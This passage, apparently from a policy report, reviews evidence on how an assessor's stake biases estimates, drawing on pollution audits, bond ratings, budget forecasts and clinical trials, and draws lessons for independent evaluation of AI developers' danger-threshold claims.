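Gujarat adopted part of the package statewide in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and plants pay a fixed fee, but 3ie found that the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecks by 2019. Rechecking a sample of audits now would help show how well random assignment and fixed fees work on their own. It would also show whether the trial's results last, since auditors and the people who recheck their work might start to collude over time.

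Italy offers better evidence on changing only who chooses the assessor. Its towns must have their budgets audited, and mayors used to control the choice of auditor. From December 2012, whenever an auditor's three-year term ended, the government chose the next one by random draw. The national rules on auditors' pay did not change. Because terms ended at different times, *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not, using data on 5,603 municipalities.

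Towns with randomly chosen auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax. The effect seemed stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed. This fits the idea that auditors had been lenient to keep their jobs.

The reform also tested whether making auditors more independent loses too much information. Before it, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited. Afterwards, fewer than 1% did, and about 60% of the auditor pool was new to municipal auditing. In small towns, most of the improvement came from places that drew a newcomer. Local knowledge may still have been useful, but losing it did not outweigh the reform's benefits.

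Vannutelli measured towns' finances rather than the accuracy of the auditors' reports, so the Italian results are only indirect evidence about estimates. Italian auditors also advise towns throughout the year, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. Some of the people constrained by the change disliked it, and in 2019 large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

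India's Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) take a similar step nationally. They require random assignment of auditors but leave the payment of fees to later guidelines. They also mention audits that a project's owner assigns, without explaining how these fit with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) noted that the rules ban other financial ties between auditors and companies but do not address the conflict of interest that the audit fee itself can create.

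### Who pays for bond ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a rating is a grade for how likely the borrower is to repay it. The two best-known rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge investors for ratings but later began to charge issuers, the organisations that borrow the money. An issuer wants a high rating because it can borrow more cheaply with one.

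Moody's began charging issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012). For the four years in between, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. Their paper, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. This rules out many other explanations for a change in S&P's ratings. If the economy had improved in 1974, for example, both agencies should have raised their ratings, and the difference between them should have stayed about the same.

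S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, but rose to the same level after issuers began to pay. They rose only for bonds where S&P had a larger conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues identified by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. If S&P had become more generous in general, its ratings of other bonds should have risen too.

This is strong evidence that payment affected the ratings, but it does not show which ratings were more accurate, because S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid it. After 1974, an investor could have taken the agencies' agreement as confirmation that both were right, although both now had the same reason to be generous.

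Defaults provide a better test of accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for these companies' bonds than for others with the same rating. Mählmann thinks some companies had learned to manipulate the information they gave the agency, or to pressure it.

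A conflict of interest can also produce different estimates within a single rating agency. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of ratings for collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from many loans. One team at the agency rated new products and was closer to the business side, while another monitored the products afterwards. Like NASA's engineers, the monitoring team made more accurate judgments than its colleagues in the same organisation. The size of the difference between the two teams' judgments helped to predict later downgrades.

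Charging investors does not remove every incentive to inflate ratings. Some financial rules let investors hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor who wants the higher interest on a risky bond may want the agency to rate it as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. This result concerns upgrades, so it does not show whether investor-paid or issuer-paid agencies predict defaults better. It suggests that changing who pays helps only if the new payer wants an accurate assessment.

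The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) concludes that charging issuers for ratings gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even around the 2008 financial crisis, higher-rated bonds and mortgage products defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones.

But ratings can rank investments correctly and still make all of them look safer than they are. Suppose an agency's top grade implies a 1% chance of default and its next grade implies 5%, but the actual rates are 10% and 30%. The ranking is right, but anyone who used the grades to decide how much risk to take would have taken far too much. An evaluator could likewise rank AI models correctly by danger while wrongly placing all of them below a threshold.

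### Does reputation keep paid assessors honest?

Defenders of paid assessors argue that the need to protect a reputation keeps assessors honest. Issuers pay for a rating because investors trust it, so an agency that inflated every rating would eventually lose that trust and then its customers. This pressure should work best when others can soon see whether the assessor was right and when losing one client would barely reduce the assessor's income.

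Evidence from Gujarat provides some support for the argument. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than rechecks found, and the worst understated it by about 1.5 standard deviations. But a few firms were close to accurate and still found clients.

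Audit firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy seemed to charge 12% more than those at the 25th, although with so few firms this could be due to chance. The more accurate firms' clients also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. The researchers' best explanation is that relatively clean plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants chose lenient ones.

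If so, some honest auditors benefited from their reputation, but the market as a whole did not become honest. A firm can also have one reputation with regulators and another with clients. An AI developer that expects a good result might likewise choose a strict evaluator, while one worried about its model has a reason to choose a lenient one or none.

There is a similar dispute over carbon offsets, which let a company pay for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making its own. Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that more than 80% of the credits issued may not represent real cuts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025), they blame financial incentives and unconscious bias among auditors whom the project developers choose and pay.

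Verra, which registers carbon credits, disagrees. Its *Beyond the Headlines* argues that companies in almost every regulated industry pay for their own audits, and that independence depends on oversight and accountability rather than on who pays. Verra has a stake in the credits' reputation, but the Gujarat trial partly supports its argument, because rechecks may have caused much of the improvement. The trial also shows that formal oversight isn't enough. Gujarat already had certificates, limits on repeat audits and the threat of a ban, and its auditors still filed false reports.

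### Looking for bias near a threshold

Asking for numbers instead of phrases such as "very low" makes estimates easier to check, but assessors can still report dishonest numbers. Gujarat's auditors reported precise figures, many of them probably invented. The bias was concentrated near the legal limit, where a small change in the figure could matter a lot to the client. The bond studies do not measure whether ratings cluster around a threshold, but S&P's ratings also rose selectively, for bonds that brought in higher fees or had weaker credit.

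A regulator could use such patterns to look for bias before it knows the true values. If 19% of honest readings fall just below a limit, one such reading is unremarkable, but the chance that five independent readings would all fall there is about 1 in 4,000. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's "less than 2" is weak evidence of bias on its own, but a long series of estimates that each fell just short of a threshold would be suspicious.

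The regulator would still need to rule out innocent explanations. A model that improves gradually may be just below a threshold for a while, and a developer may stop there to avoid stronger requirements. In Gujarat, the rechecks showed whether the bunching came from the readings or from the plants' actual emissions.

Rechecks would work for only some estimates about AI. A second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests on the same model, and a central fund could pay the evaluator more if the scores matched. But nobody can recheck in this way whether a model would enable a novice to build a biological weapon, and paying evaluators to agree with a second team's judgment would encourage them to guess what that team will conclude. Even without rechecks, choosing evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would remove their incentive to please the developer. Few AI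 evaluators are fully free of that incentive now, even when they take no money from the companies they assess.

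## Government budget forecasts by finance ministries and by independent bodies

Governments plan their budgets around forecasts of how fast the economy will grow and how much they will have to borrow. In most countries, the government makes these forecasts itself, and it has a stake in them because a favorable forecast lets it avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. Some countries have given all or part of the job to independent experts. The actual figures come out within a few years, so economists can measure the errors.

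Bias is the average of a forecaster's signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Accuracy depends on the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. A forecaster who is 2 points too high one year and 2 points too low the next has no bias, but an average absolute error of 2 points.

### Optimism in 33 countries

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official forecasts from 33 countries, 26 of them in Europe. On average, governments expected faster growth and healthier budgets than they got, and they were more optimistic the further ahead they forecast.

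| Years ahead | Growth overestimated by | Budget balance overestimated by |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2% of GDP |
| Two | 1.1 percentage points | 0.8% of GDP |
| Three | 1.8 percentage points | 1.5% of GDP |

American and British government forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3% of GDP, about the size of the two countries' average deficits. Both governments kept forecasting that their deficits would disappear, which never happened. Forecasts by the governments of Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were too pessimistic on average.

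Any forecaster makes larger errors about the more distant future, but honest errors should roughly cancel out. Frankel suggests that greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. Much of the budget error came from the growth forecasts. For each percentage point that growth fell short of forecast, the budget balance was worse than forecast by about half a percent of GDP.

Governments were also more optimistic in booms. When output was at its long-run trend, the average three-year budget forecast was too optimistic by about 1.4% of GDP, and each 1% of output above trend added another 0.3%. In 2001, for example, the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to approve long-term tax cuts and spending increases. The ten-year outlook soon changed to a deficit of $5 trillion.

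The financial crisis may account for part of this pattern. Many of the European three-year records cover only 2001 to 2009, so they include forecasts that governments made during the mid-2000s boom for the crisis years of 2008 and 2009. A forecaster with no stake could easily have missed the crisis too, so these many errors are weaker evidence of wishful thinking than they seem.

### How a deficit limit affects forecasts

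Countries that use the euro must follow the Stability and Growth Pact, which originally limited their deficits to 3% of GDP and threatened to fine governments that could not get back below the limit. A government could put off unpopular cuts by forecasting that its deficit would soon fall. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, most euro countries with deficits above 3% made such forecasts every year until crisis hit in 2010.

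Frankel tested whether the pact made forecasts worse. Euro countries' budget forecasts for two years ahead were more optimistic than other countries' by 0.9% of GDP. The differences at one and three years were smaller and could have been due to chance, though within western Europe the three-year difference was about 1% of GDP.

Most of the extra optimism appeared in booms. In euro countries, each 1% of output above the trend added about 0.5% of GDP to the error in a two-year forecast, roughly twice the figure for all countries together. This suggests that booms had a larger effect in euro countries, but Frankel's equations include a boom effect only for those countries, so they do not directly test the difference.

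The euro countries may also have differed from the others before they joined. Italy and other Mediterranean countries had to work hardest to meet the conditions for joining, and several studies found the most biased forecasts there. The large American and British errors show that government forecasts can be very optimistic without the pact.

Frankel cites a study by Brück and Stephan, which concluded that euro governments had manipulated their deficit forecasts before elections since the pact began. This also makes it more likely that incentives mattered, because sincere optimism would not normally depend on when elections are held.

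The other finding concerns the five years before a country joined the euro. Governments overestimated growth in those years, but Frankel found no optimistic bias in their budget forecasts. To get in, a country had to report an actual deficit that was low enough, so a flattering forecast gained it nothing. (It still had a reason to flatter the accounts themselves.)

Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s but overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target. Like Norway's road agency, which seems to have inflated its estimates to avoid overruns, the Canadian government had more to fear from a bad result than from a pessimistic forecast.

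A developer that must add costly safeguards once it expects its model to cross a danger threshold has a reason to forecast that the model won't cross it yet, just as a finance ministry near the deficit limit has a reason to forecast a smaller deficit. Stricter obligations strengthen that reason unless somebody else makes the forecast.

A rule could instead apply only to observed results, as the conditions for joining the euro did. But by the time anyone observes a dangerous capability, it may be too late to prepare, which is a good reason for Anthropic's AI-research threshold to cover expectations too. Another option is to penalise a developer whose reassuring forecast turns out to be wrong, which would encourage caution only where someone can later check the forecast.

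### Chile's expert panels

In 2000, Chile took the most easily manipulated parts of its budget forecast away from government officials. The government relies heavily on revenue from copper, whose price varies a lot, so it sets a target for the structural balance, which is what the budget balance would be if output and the copper price were at their long-run levels. The actual deficit may exceed the target only to the extent that output or the copper price is below its long-run level.

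Each year, one panel of experts estimates how far output is from its trend, and another estimates the medium-term price of copper. The finance ministry uses these estimates to calculate how much the government may borrow, but politicians still decide how to tax and spend.

Suppose, for example, that the target is a balanced budget and that each 1% by which output falls short of its trend costs the government 0.5% of GDP. If the panel decides that output is 2% below trend, the government may run a deficit of 1% of GDP. A ministry that made this judgment itself could put the shortfall at 6% and allow itself a deficit of 3%. Nobody can observe the trend directly, so critics would struggle to prove the ministry wrong. An AI developer has similar freedom when it judges how fast its research would have progressed without AI's help.

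Chile saved most of the extra revenue when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, even though this made the government very unpopular. By 2007 it was a net creditor, and it could afford to increase spending in the 2009 recession. The government's year-ahead forecasts were too pessimistic on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and by 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance.

Frankel credits the institutions that Chile created in 2000, but these averages cover 1977 to 2009. The panels existed for at most ten of those 33 years, so Chile may have forecast cautiously before it created them.

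Chile's forecasts were also still biased. They were too pessimistic by an average of 1.4% of GDP, while forecasts for all 33 countries at the same horizon were too optimistic by an average of 0.2%. Some of Chile's pessimism probably came from an unexpected rise in copper prices, and a country that depends on copper may be wise to forecast cautiously. But Chile's record is better evidence that a government can avoid optimism than that expert panels make forecasts more accurate.

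### Britain before and after 2010

Until 2010, Britain's finance ministry, the Treasury, produced the official forecasts of the economy and government borrowing. The government then gave the whole job to a new independent body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR).

British official forecasts of government borrowing have long been too optimistic. *Chancellors responses to economic news* (2023), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research organisation, compares borrowing in each year with the series of official forecasts for that year. Since 1982–83, borrowing has been higher than the median forecast about three-quarters of the time. Forecasts were especially optimistic in some periods, including the 2010s, when the independent Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produced them.

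The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (January 2023) compares its record with the Treasury's over the previous 20 years. The table covers forecasts three years ahead, with growth errors in percentage points and borrowing errors as a percentage of GDP.

| | Treasury | OBR |
|---|---|---|
| Bias: median overestimate of growth | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Bias: median underestimate of borrowing | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy: median absolute error, growth | 0.8 | 0.6 |
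| Accuracy: median absolute error, borrowing | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy: mean absolute error, growth | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy: mean absolute error, borrowing | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The OBR was slightly less biased than the Treasury, and its typical (median) error was about a fifth to a quarter smaller. But its mean errors were larger, mainly because of the pandemic. The OBR's detailed tables give slightly different medians for the Treasury's absolute errors, of 0.7 for growth and 1.7 for borrowing. The OBR's 2.6 in the last row is the average of its individual forecasts. Its summary gives 3.9, which does not match those forecasts or the OBR's statement that its mean error was only "somewhat larger" than the Treasury's.

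Only 4 of the OBR's 19 three-year growth forecasts were for the pandemic years 2020 and 2021, but they account for 83% of the total absolute error. Leaving them out reduces the mean error from 2.4 to about 0.5 percentage points. Comparing that figure with the Treasury's 1.3 would be unfair, because the Treasury's average still includes the financial crisis.

The OBR's borrowing forecasts were also biased before the pandemic. Of its 16 earlier three-year forecasts, 13 were too low, and on average the 16 underestimated borrowing by 0.9% of GDP. The OBR says it was too optimistic about how quickly productivity would recover from the financial crisis, and could not have anticipated some of the government's later spending increases.

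Which forecaster looks more accurate can depend on the period chosen. In *OBR*, a blog post from the early years of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the journalist Conway called its record on growth "considerably worse" than the Treasury's.

More recent evaluations make political pressure seem a less likely cause of the OBR's errors. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the OBR's five-year-ahead forecasts had overestimated annual growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and that other forecasters had made similar errors. MNI, a financial news service, reported that the OBR's one-year-ahead forecasts had underestimated growth by 0.4 points.

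The governments in Frankel's study, by contrast, overestimated growth even one year ahead. Their stake in the forecasts may therefore explain some of the short-term optimism, but forecasters with nothing to gain are also too optimistic over the long term. The comparison is rough because the countries and years differ.

### The government still controls some of the inputs

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) describes a large recent error. In March 2024, the OBR forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the financial year 2024–25. The government borrowed £152 billion, £65 billion more than forecast. Tax revenue was close to the forecast, but spending was much higher because inflation and interest rates stayed high and a new government increased departments' budgets.

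ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, attributes £25 billion of the difference to changes in policy. That part was not a forecasting mistake in the usual sense, because the OBR has to assume that the government will follow its stated policies, even if they look unlikely to last. But the spending increases included £10 billion for pressures that the Treasury knew about in March 2024 but had not reported to the OBR. About 15% of the error therefore involved information that the old in-house forecasters could probably have obtained more easily.

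Governments can also choose assumptions that make an independent forecast look better. In evidence to the Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*The UK's fiscal framework*, 2025), Tom Josephs of the OBR said that when Britain's borrowing targets were five years away, the government often had no detailed spending plans for the last two or three years, so it could easily "pencil in" a figure that met the target.

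The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes independent forecasts for Congress. American politicians have passed tax cuts that would officially expire, while saying publicly that they intended to extend them. The CBO had to assume that the cuts would expire, so it forecast a limited loss of revenue. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if a developer asked it to assume that unbuilt safeguards would work.

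The OBR's official role helps it obtain information. Josephs told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the government uses the OBR's numbers to produce the Budget, so the OBR needs access to government data. Similar bodies in other countries often comment "from the sidelines" and see less of that data. This suggests that an outside AI evaluator might get better access if its estimate were the official one rather than a comment on the developer's.

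The Treasury is responsible for recruiting the committee that leads the OBR, according to the OBR's annual report for 2025–26, so the two are not completely separate. Frankel suggests legally protecting the members of bodies like Chile's panels from dismissal, as many countries do for the heads of their central banks.

### Comparing forecasters in the same years

The British comparison has a basic weakness, because the Treasury's and the OBR's forecasts cover different decades. If a country creates an independent body after a run of unusually bad forecasts, the next ones will probably be better even without the new body. Governments that agree to give up control of their forecasts may also be the ones that already wanted honest forecasts.

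Comparing forecasters in the same years avoids the first problem, since they all face the same shocks. Frankel cites two such studies. In the United States, Frendreis and Tatalovich found that the White House budget office was less accurate than the CBO and the central bank on growth, inflation and unemployment. In Japan, Ashiya found that official growth forecasts made 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high on average, and significantly less accurate than private ones. In both studies the forecasters with less at stake were more accurate, though they may also have had better methods or staff.

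The OBR, by contrast, has been about as accurate as outside forecasters. Laura Gardiner, its chief of staff, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that nobody should expect it to beat their average. It has the same information about the economy as they do, and averaging many forecasts removes some of the individual errors. The OBR knows more about the public finances, but unlike outsiders it must accept the government's stated spending plans.

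A finance ministry can also forecast realistically. In the Netherlands, an economics agency forecast growth, but the finance ministry still forecast revenue. Beetsma and colleagues, whose work Frankel summarises, found that recent Dutch forecasts lacked the optimism common elsewhere in the European Union. They partly credit a new policy of basing budgets on long-run trends. A government that plans around the trend has less to gain from an optimistic forecast for any one year.

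### Removing bias without improving accuracy

An independent forecaster can remove a ministry's bias and still be no more accurate on average. Suppose unpredictable shocks push the deficit 5% of GDP above or below its expected level, equally often. An unbiased forecast is then wrong by 5 points every year. A ministry that always forecasts 1 point too low is wrong by 6 points in bad years and 4 in good ones, so its average absolute error is also 5. Removing the bias leaves this average unchanged as long as the shocks are larger than the bias and equally likely in both directions.

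Even without large shocks, an independent forecaster with less information than the ministry can be less biased but no more accurate. Suppose a ministry's deficit forecast is always 1 point too low, while an independent forecaster's is 1 point too low half the time and 1 point too high the other half. Their average absolute error is the same, but only the ministry's forecasts are biased.

Removing the bias would still be worthwhile. A government that borrows 1% of GDP more than it planned every year adds about 10% of GDP in unplanned debt over a decade, whereas errors in both directions would largely cancel out. A single biased forecast can also change a decision when the true figure is near a threshold. If the deficit limit is 3% of GDP, a government that expects a deficit of 3.5% but reports 2.5% avoids having to make cuts, while one that expects 6% and reports 5% is still far above the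 limit.

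## Clinical trials: independent committees against the trial's own investigators

Doctors who test a treatment usually hope that it works, which can bias their judgement of the results. One safeguard is to have someone outside the trial judge the results. Another is blinding, where the people who judge the results do not know which patients received the treatment. Blinded assessors may still have a stake in the outcome, but they lack the information they would need to act on it.

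Four kinds of board review clinical trials, and only some of them make judgments that anyone can check.

| Board | What it judges | Can anyone check the judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review board | Whether a proposed trial's expected benefits justify its risks | Rarely, because boards seldom state probabilities and rejected trials produce no results |
| Data monitoring committee | Whether a trial should continue, given its results so far | Partly, because a trial that stops early leaves no final result |
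| Outcome committee | Whether an event in a patient's records counts as, for example, a stroke | Yes, because other specialists can classify the same records |
| Drug regulator's advisory panel | Whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks | Partly, because only approved drugs build up a record of wide use |

### Assessors who know the treatment

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials with 4,391 patients. In each trial, some assessors knew which treatment the patients had received, while others judged the same outcome without knowing. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed.

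They compared the two sets of judgments using odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of patients who fail divided by the number who do not. The odds ratio is the treated group's odds divided by the control group's, so a lower ratio makes the treatment look better. Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received produced odds ratios 36% lower on average than assessors who did not know (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

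These assessors saw fewer failures in both groups, but the difference was larger among treated patients:

| Failures recorded in all trials | Treated patients | Control patients |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors who did not know the treatment | 649 | 686 |
| Assessors who knew the treatment | 421 | 563 |
| Difference | −35% | −18% |

The two sets of assessors still agreed in most cases, typically 78% in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the bias in a typical trial.

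Misjudging a few patients can change a trial's result. Suppose a treatment fails in 40 of 100 treated patients, compared with 50 of 100 in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). If an optimistic assessor counts six of the treated failures as successes, the difference becomes 34 against 50, which is statistically significant (p = 0.02), even though the assessor was wrong about only 3% of the 200 patients. Similarly, an outside evaluator may agree with most of an AI developer's individual claims but disagree on the few that decide whether a model is below a threshold.

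Hróbjartsson and colleagues also scored how involved in the trial the assessors were if they knew which treatment patients had received, as a rough measure of how much those assessors wanted the trial to succeed. The researchers found no clear relationship between involvement and bias, though with only 21 trials they could have missed one. It remains possible that expectations distort judgment even in people with little at stake.

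The bias also varied greatly between trials. In six of them, the assessors who knew the treatment were no more optimistic than those who didn't. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against using 36% as a standard correction. The British government, by contrast, does make standard additions to the estimated cost of roads and railways.

Assessors who rated patients on a scale showed a similar bias. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials* analyzed 16 trials and found that assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received exaggerated its effect by 68%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 230%.

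Blinding matters much less when the outcome leaves little room for judgment, as with death. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports almost no average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors across objective and subjective outcomes combined. Such comparisons are weaker than those of Hróbjartsson and colleagues, because the trials also differ in their treatments and patients.

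### Who sponsors the trial

Even when assessors are blinded, a company can choose which trials to run or publish. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined 75 papers on the effects of company funding. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

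Poor blinding cannot explain the difference, since company-sponsored studies were more likely to have satisfactory blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, so the authors may introduce some of the bias when they interpret the results, after the assessors have finished.

Companies might also get better results because they test better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

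All the trials Oostrom studied were double-blind, meaning neither patients nor the researchers assessing them were supposed to know who was taking which drug. A drug still appeared 49% more effective, relative to the others in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved.

The main cause seems to have been selective publication. Companies were much more likely to publish a trial if their own drug did well. Oostrom estimates that this could account for 50% to 90% of the effect, though the estimate relies on strong assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen. Observable differences in how companies designed their trials explained only about 4% of the effect.

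Selective publication can create this bias even if every trial is run honestly. If two drugs are equally good, each trial has an even chance of favouring the company's drug. A company that runs four trials has a 94% chance of getting at least one favourable result to publish.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that researchers did not register in advance. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after this change, and also among registered trials. Other rules and attitudes were changing at the same time, so registration may not be the only cause. A public register of planned AI evaluations would at least let outsiders notice missing results.

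### Investigators' forecasts of their own trials

Researchers have also scored investigators' forecasts against actual outcomes, which is rarely possible for judgments about AI danger. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the leaders of newly registered trials for the probability of three events. On the Brier score, lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

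| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result for the treatment | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Recruiting the planned number of patients | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three. They had some ability to tell which treatments would succeed, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. They were worst at forecasting their own schedules, which they presumably knew more about than anyone else.

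The investigators would have done much better by using the rate at which similar trials finish on time as their forecast for every trial. Benjamin and colleagues calculated this rate as 27%, which gives a Brier score of 0.14. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the investigators, because the rate came from trials registered in the same years and nobody could have known it at the time.

Only 17% of the investigators replied, and they had no incentive to be accurate. Some may have overstated their confidence because they thought a trial's leader should sound confident.

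Outsiders may share investigators' optimism about whether a treatment works. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study, *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response* by Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues, in which neurologists forecast the results of three trials. Those working on a trial were no more optimistic about its treatment than independent experts. Three trials are too few for a general conclusion, but the result resembles the record of AI forecasters, many of whom made large errors without having a model to sell.

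### Central committees that change little

In a large trial, staff at each hospital decide whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. A central committee of specialists then often reviews the records without knowing which treatment the patient received. American and European regulators recommend such committees.

On average, independent committees make no difference to a trial's estimate of how well the treatment works. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues, covered 47 trials with 275,078 patients. It divided the odds ratio based on the local staff's judgments by the one based on the committee's. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better in the local staff's judgments than in the committee's.

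| Type of trial | Trials | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff did not know the treatment | 35 | 1.00 (0.96–1.04) |
| Local staff knew the treatment, and the committee reviewed events found independently of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48–1.12) |
| Local staff knew the treatment, and the committee reviewed only events they had found | 10 | 1.11 (0.96–1.27) |
| All | 47 | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |

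This result is compatible with the bias that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found. In three-quarters of these trials, the local staff were already blinded, so a committee had little bias to remove. Hróbjartsson and colleagues studied assessors who knew which treatment each patient received, and excluded trials in which a committee reviewed those assessors' judgments.

The two trials with independently found events had a ratio of 0.76, in the same direction as Hróbjartsson and colleagues' result. But two trials are very weak evidence, and the confidence interval includes no difference.

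A committee that reviews only the events local staff report can reject false alarms but cannot find events the staff missed. Suppose 100 patients in each group have a stroke, and staff who hope the treatment works overlook 20 of those in the treated group. The committee receives 80 cases from the treated group and 100 from the control group, and correctly confirms them all. The treatment then appears to prevent a fifth of strokes although it prevents none. Independent AI evaluators have the same problem if the developer chooses which incidents they see.

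Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies of central committees and found no trial whose result would have changed without the committee. In three large trials, local staff and the committee agreed on about 90% of events. Strokes have fairly clear criteria, and doctors can often confirm them with a brain scan.

Agreement was much lower on whether a treatment had caused a patient's serious medical problem. In one trial, local staff and the committee agreed 54% of the time. Judging causation is closer to judging whether an AI model crosses a danger threshold, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the treatment.

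Godolphin and colleagues also describe simulations of how many errors it would take to change a trial's result. Misclassifying about 2% to 6% of patients was enough if the errors favoured one group. Random errors had far less effect. In one simulated trial of 5,000 patients, staff would have had to misclassify about 65% of events at random to change the result. Separating the assessor from the trial is therefore most valuable when there is a consistent bias to remove.

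The committees cost about £2,300 for each judgment they changed, and more than £100,000 in total in two of the nine trials with cost data. However, local staff may work more carefully because they expect a committee to check them, as Gujarat's pollution auditors may have done when they expected rechecks. Comparing the committee's judgments with the local staff's within a trial would not show this benefit.

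### Reading cancer scans

Cancer trials are often open-label, meaning that doctors and patients know who receives which drug. Local doctors read the scans, and in some trials central reviewers read them again. Both follow written rules, and under the most common ones, a tumour has responded if its measured diameter shrinks by at least 30% and has progressed if it grows by at least 20% from its smallest size.

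*Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared investigators' assessments with those of independent committees in 114 reports of open-label trials. The investigators' assessments made drugs look about 5% better at delaying the cancer's progression or death (confidence interval 2% to 9%), but did not exaggerate how much drugs improved the chance that tumours would shrink.

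These figures may understate the bias. Among trials that apparently used both kinds of reader, only 62% reported both results for progression. Companies funded 93% of the trials in the analysis and may have been less willing to publish both readings when the two disagreed.

Other research mostly finds small differences. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a double-blind trial in which central reviewers changed the date of progression for 5 of 147 patients, with little effect on the result. But *Concordance in assessments between investigators and blinded independent central review* cites an analysis in which local doctors systematically overestimated how well immunotherapy delayed progression.

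The bias is easier to detect in trials without a control group. *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* (Dello Russo and Navarra, 2022) found that local doctors in these trials reported significantly higher response rates than central reviewers did.

A control group can cancel out optimism that affects all patients equally. Suppose tumours respond in 30% of treated patients and 20% of control patients, and a hopeful doctor raises both figures by a quarter, to 37.5% and 25%. The drug still appears to increase the response rate by half. Without the control group, a reader would see only the inflated 37.5%.

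Many judgments about AI danger thresholds resemble trials without a control group, because they compare a model's absolute ability with a fixed threshold. The small average differences between investigators' and independent committees' assessments in controlled cancer trials therefore offer only limited reassurance about developers' assessments of their own models.

### Ethics boards and advisory panels

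There is little evidence on whether ethics boards make research safer or better. Most countries require their approval for clinical trials, so researchers have no similar group of unreviewed trials to compare with the reviewed ones. When a board rejects a dangerous proposal, there is also no record of the harm it prevented.

*Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* cites evidence that new treatments in randomised cancer trials have turned out better than the alternative about as often as worse. This is encouraging about the system as a whole, because it is what one would expect if researchers and boards allowed such trials only when it was uncertain which treatment was better. But it does not show that the boards contributed to this pattern, or that they can recognise which particular trials are too risky.

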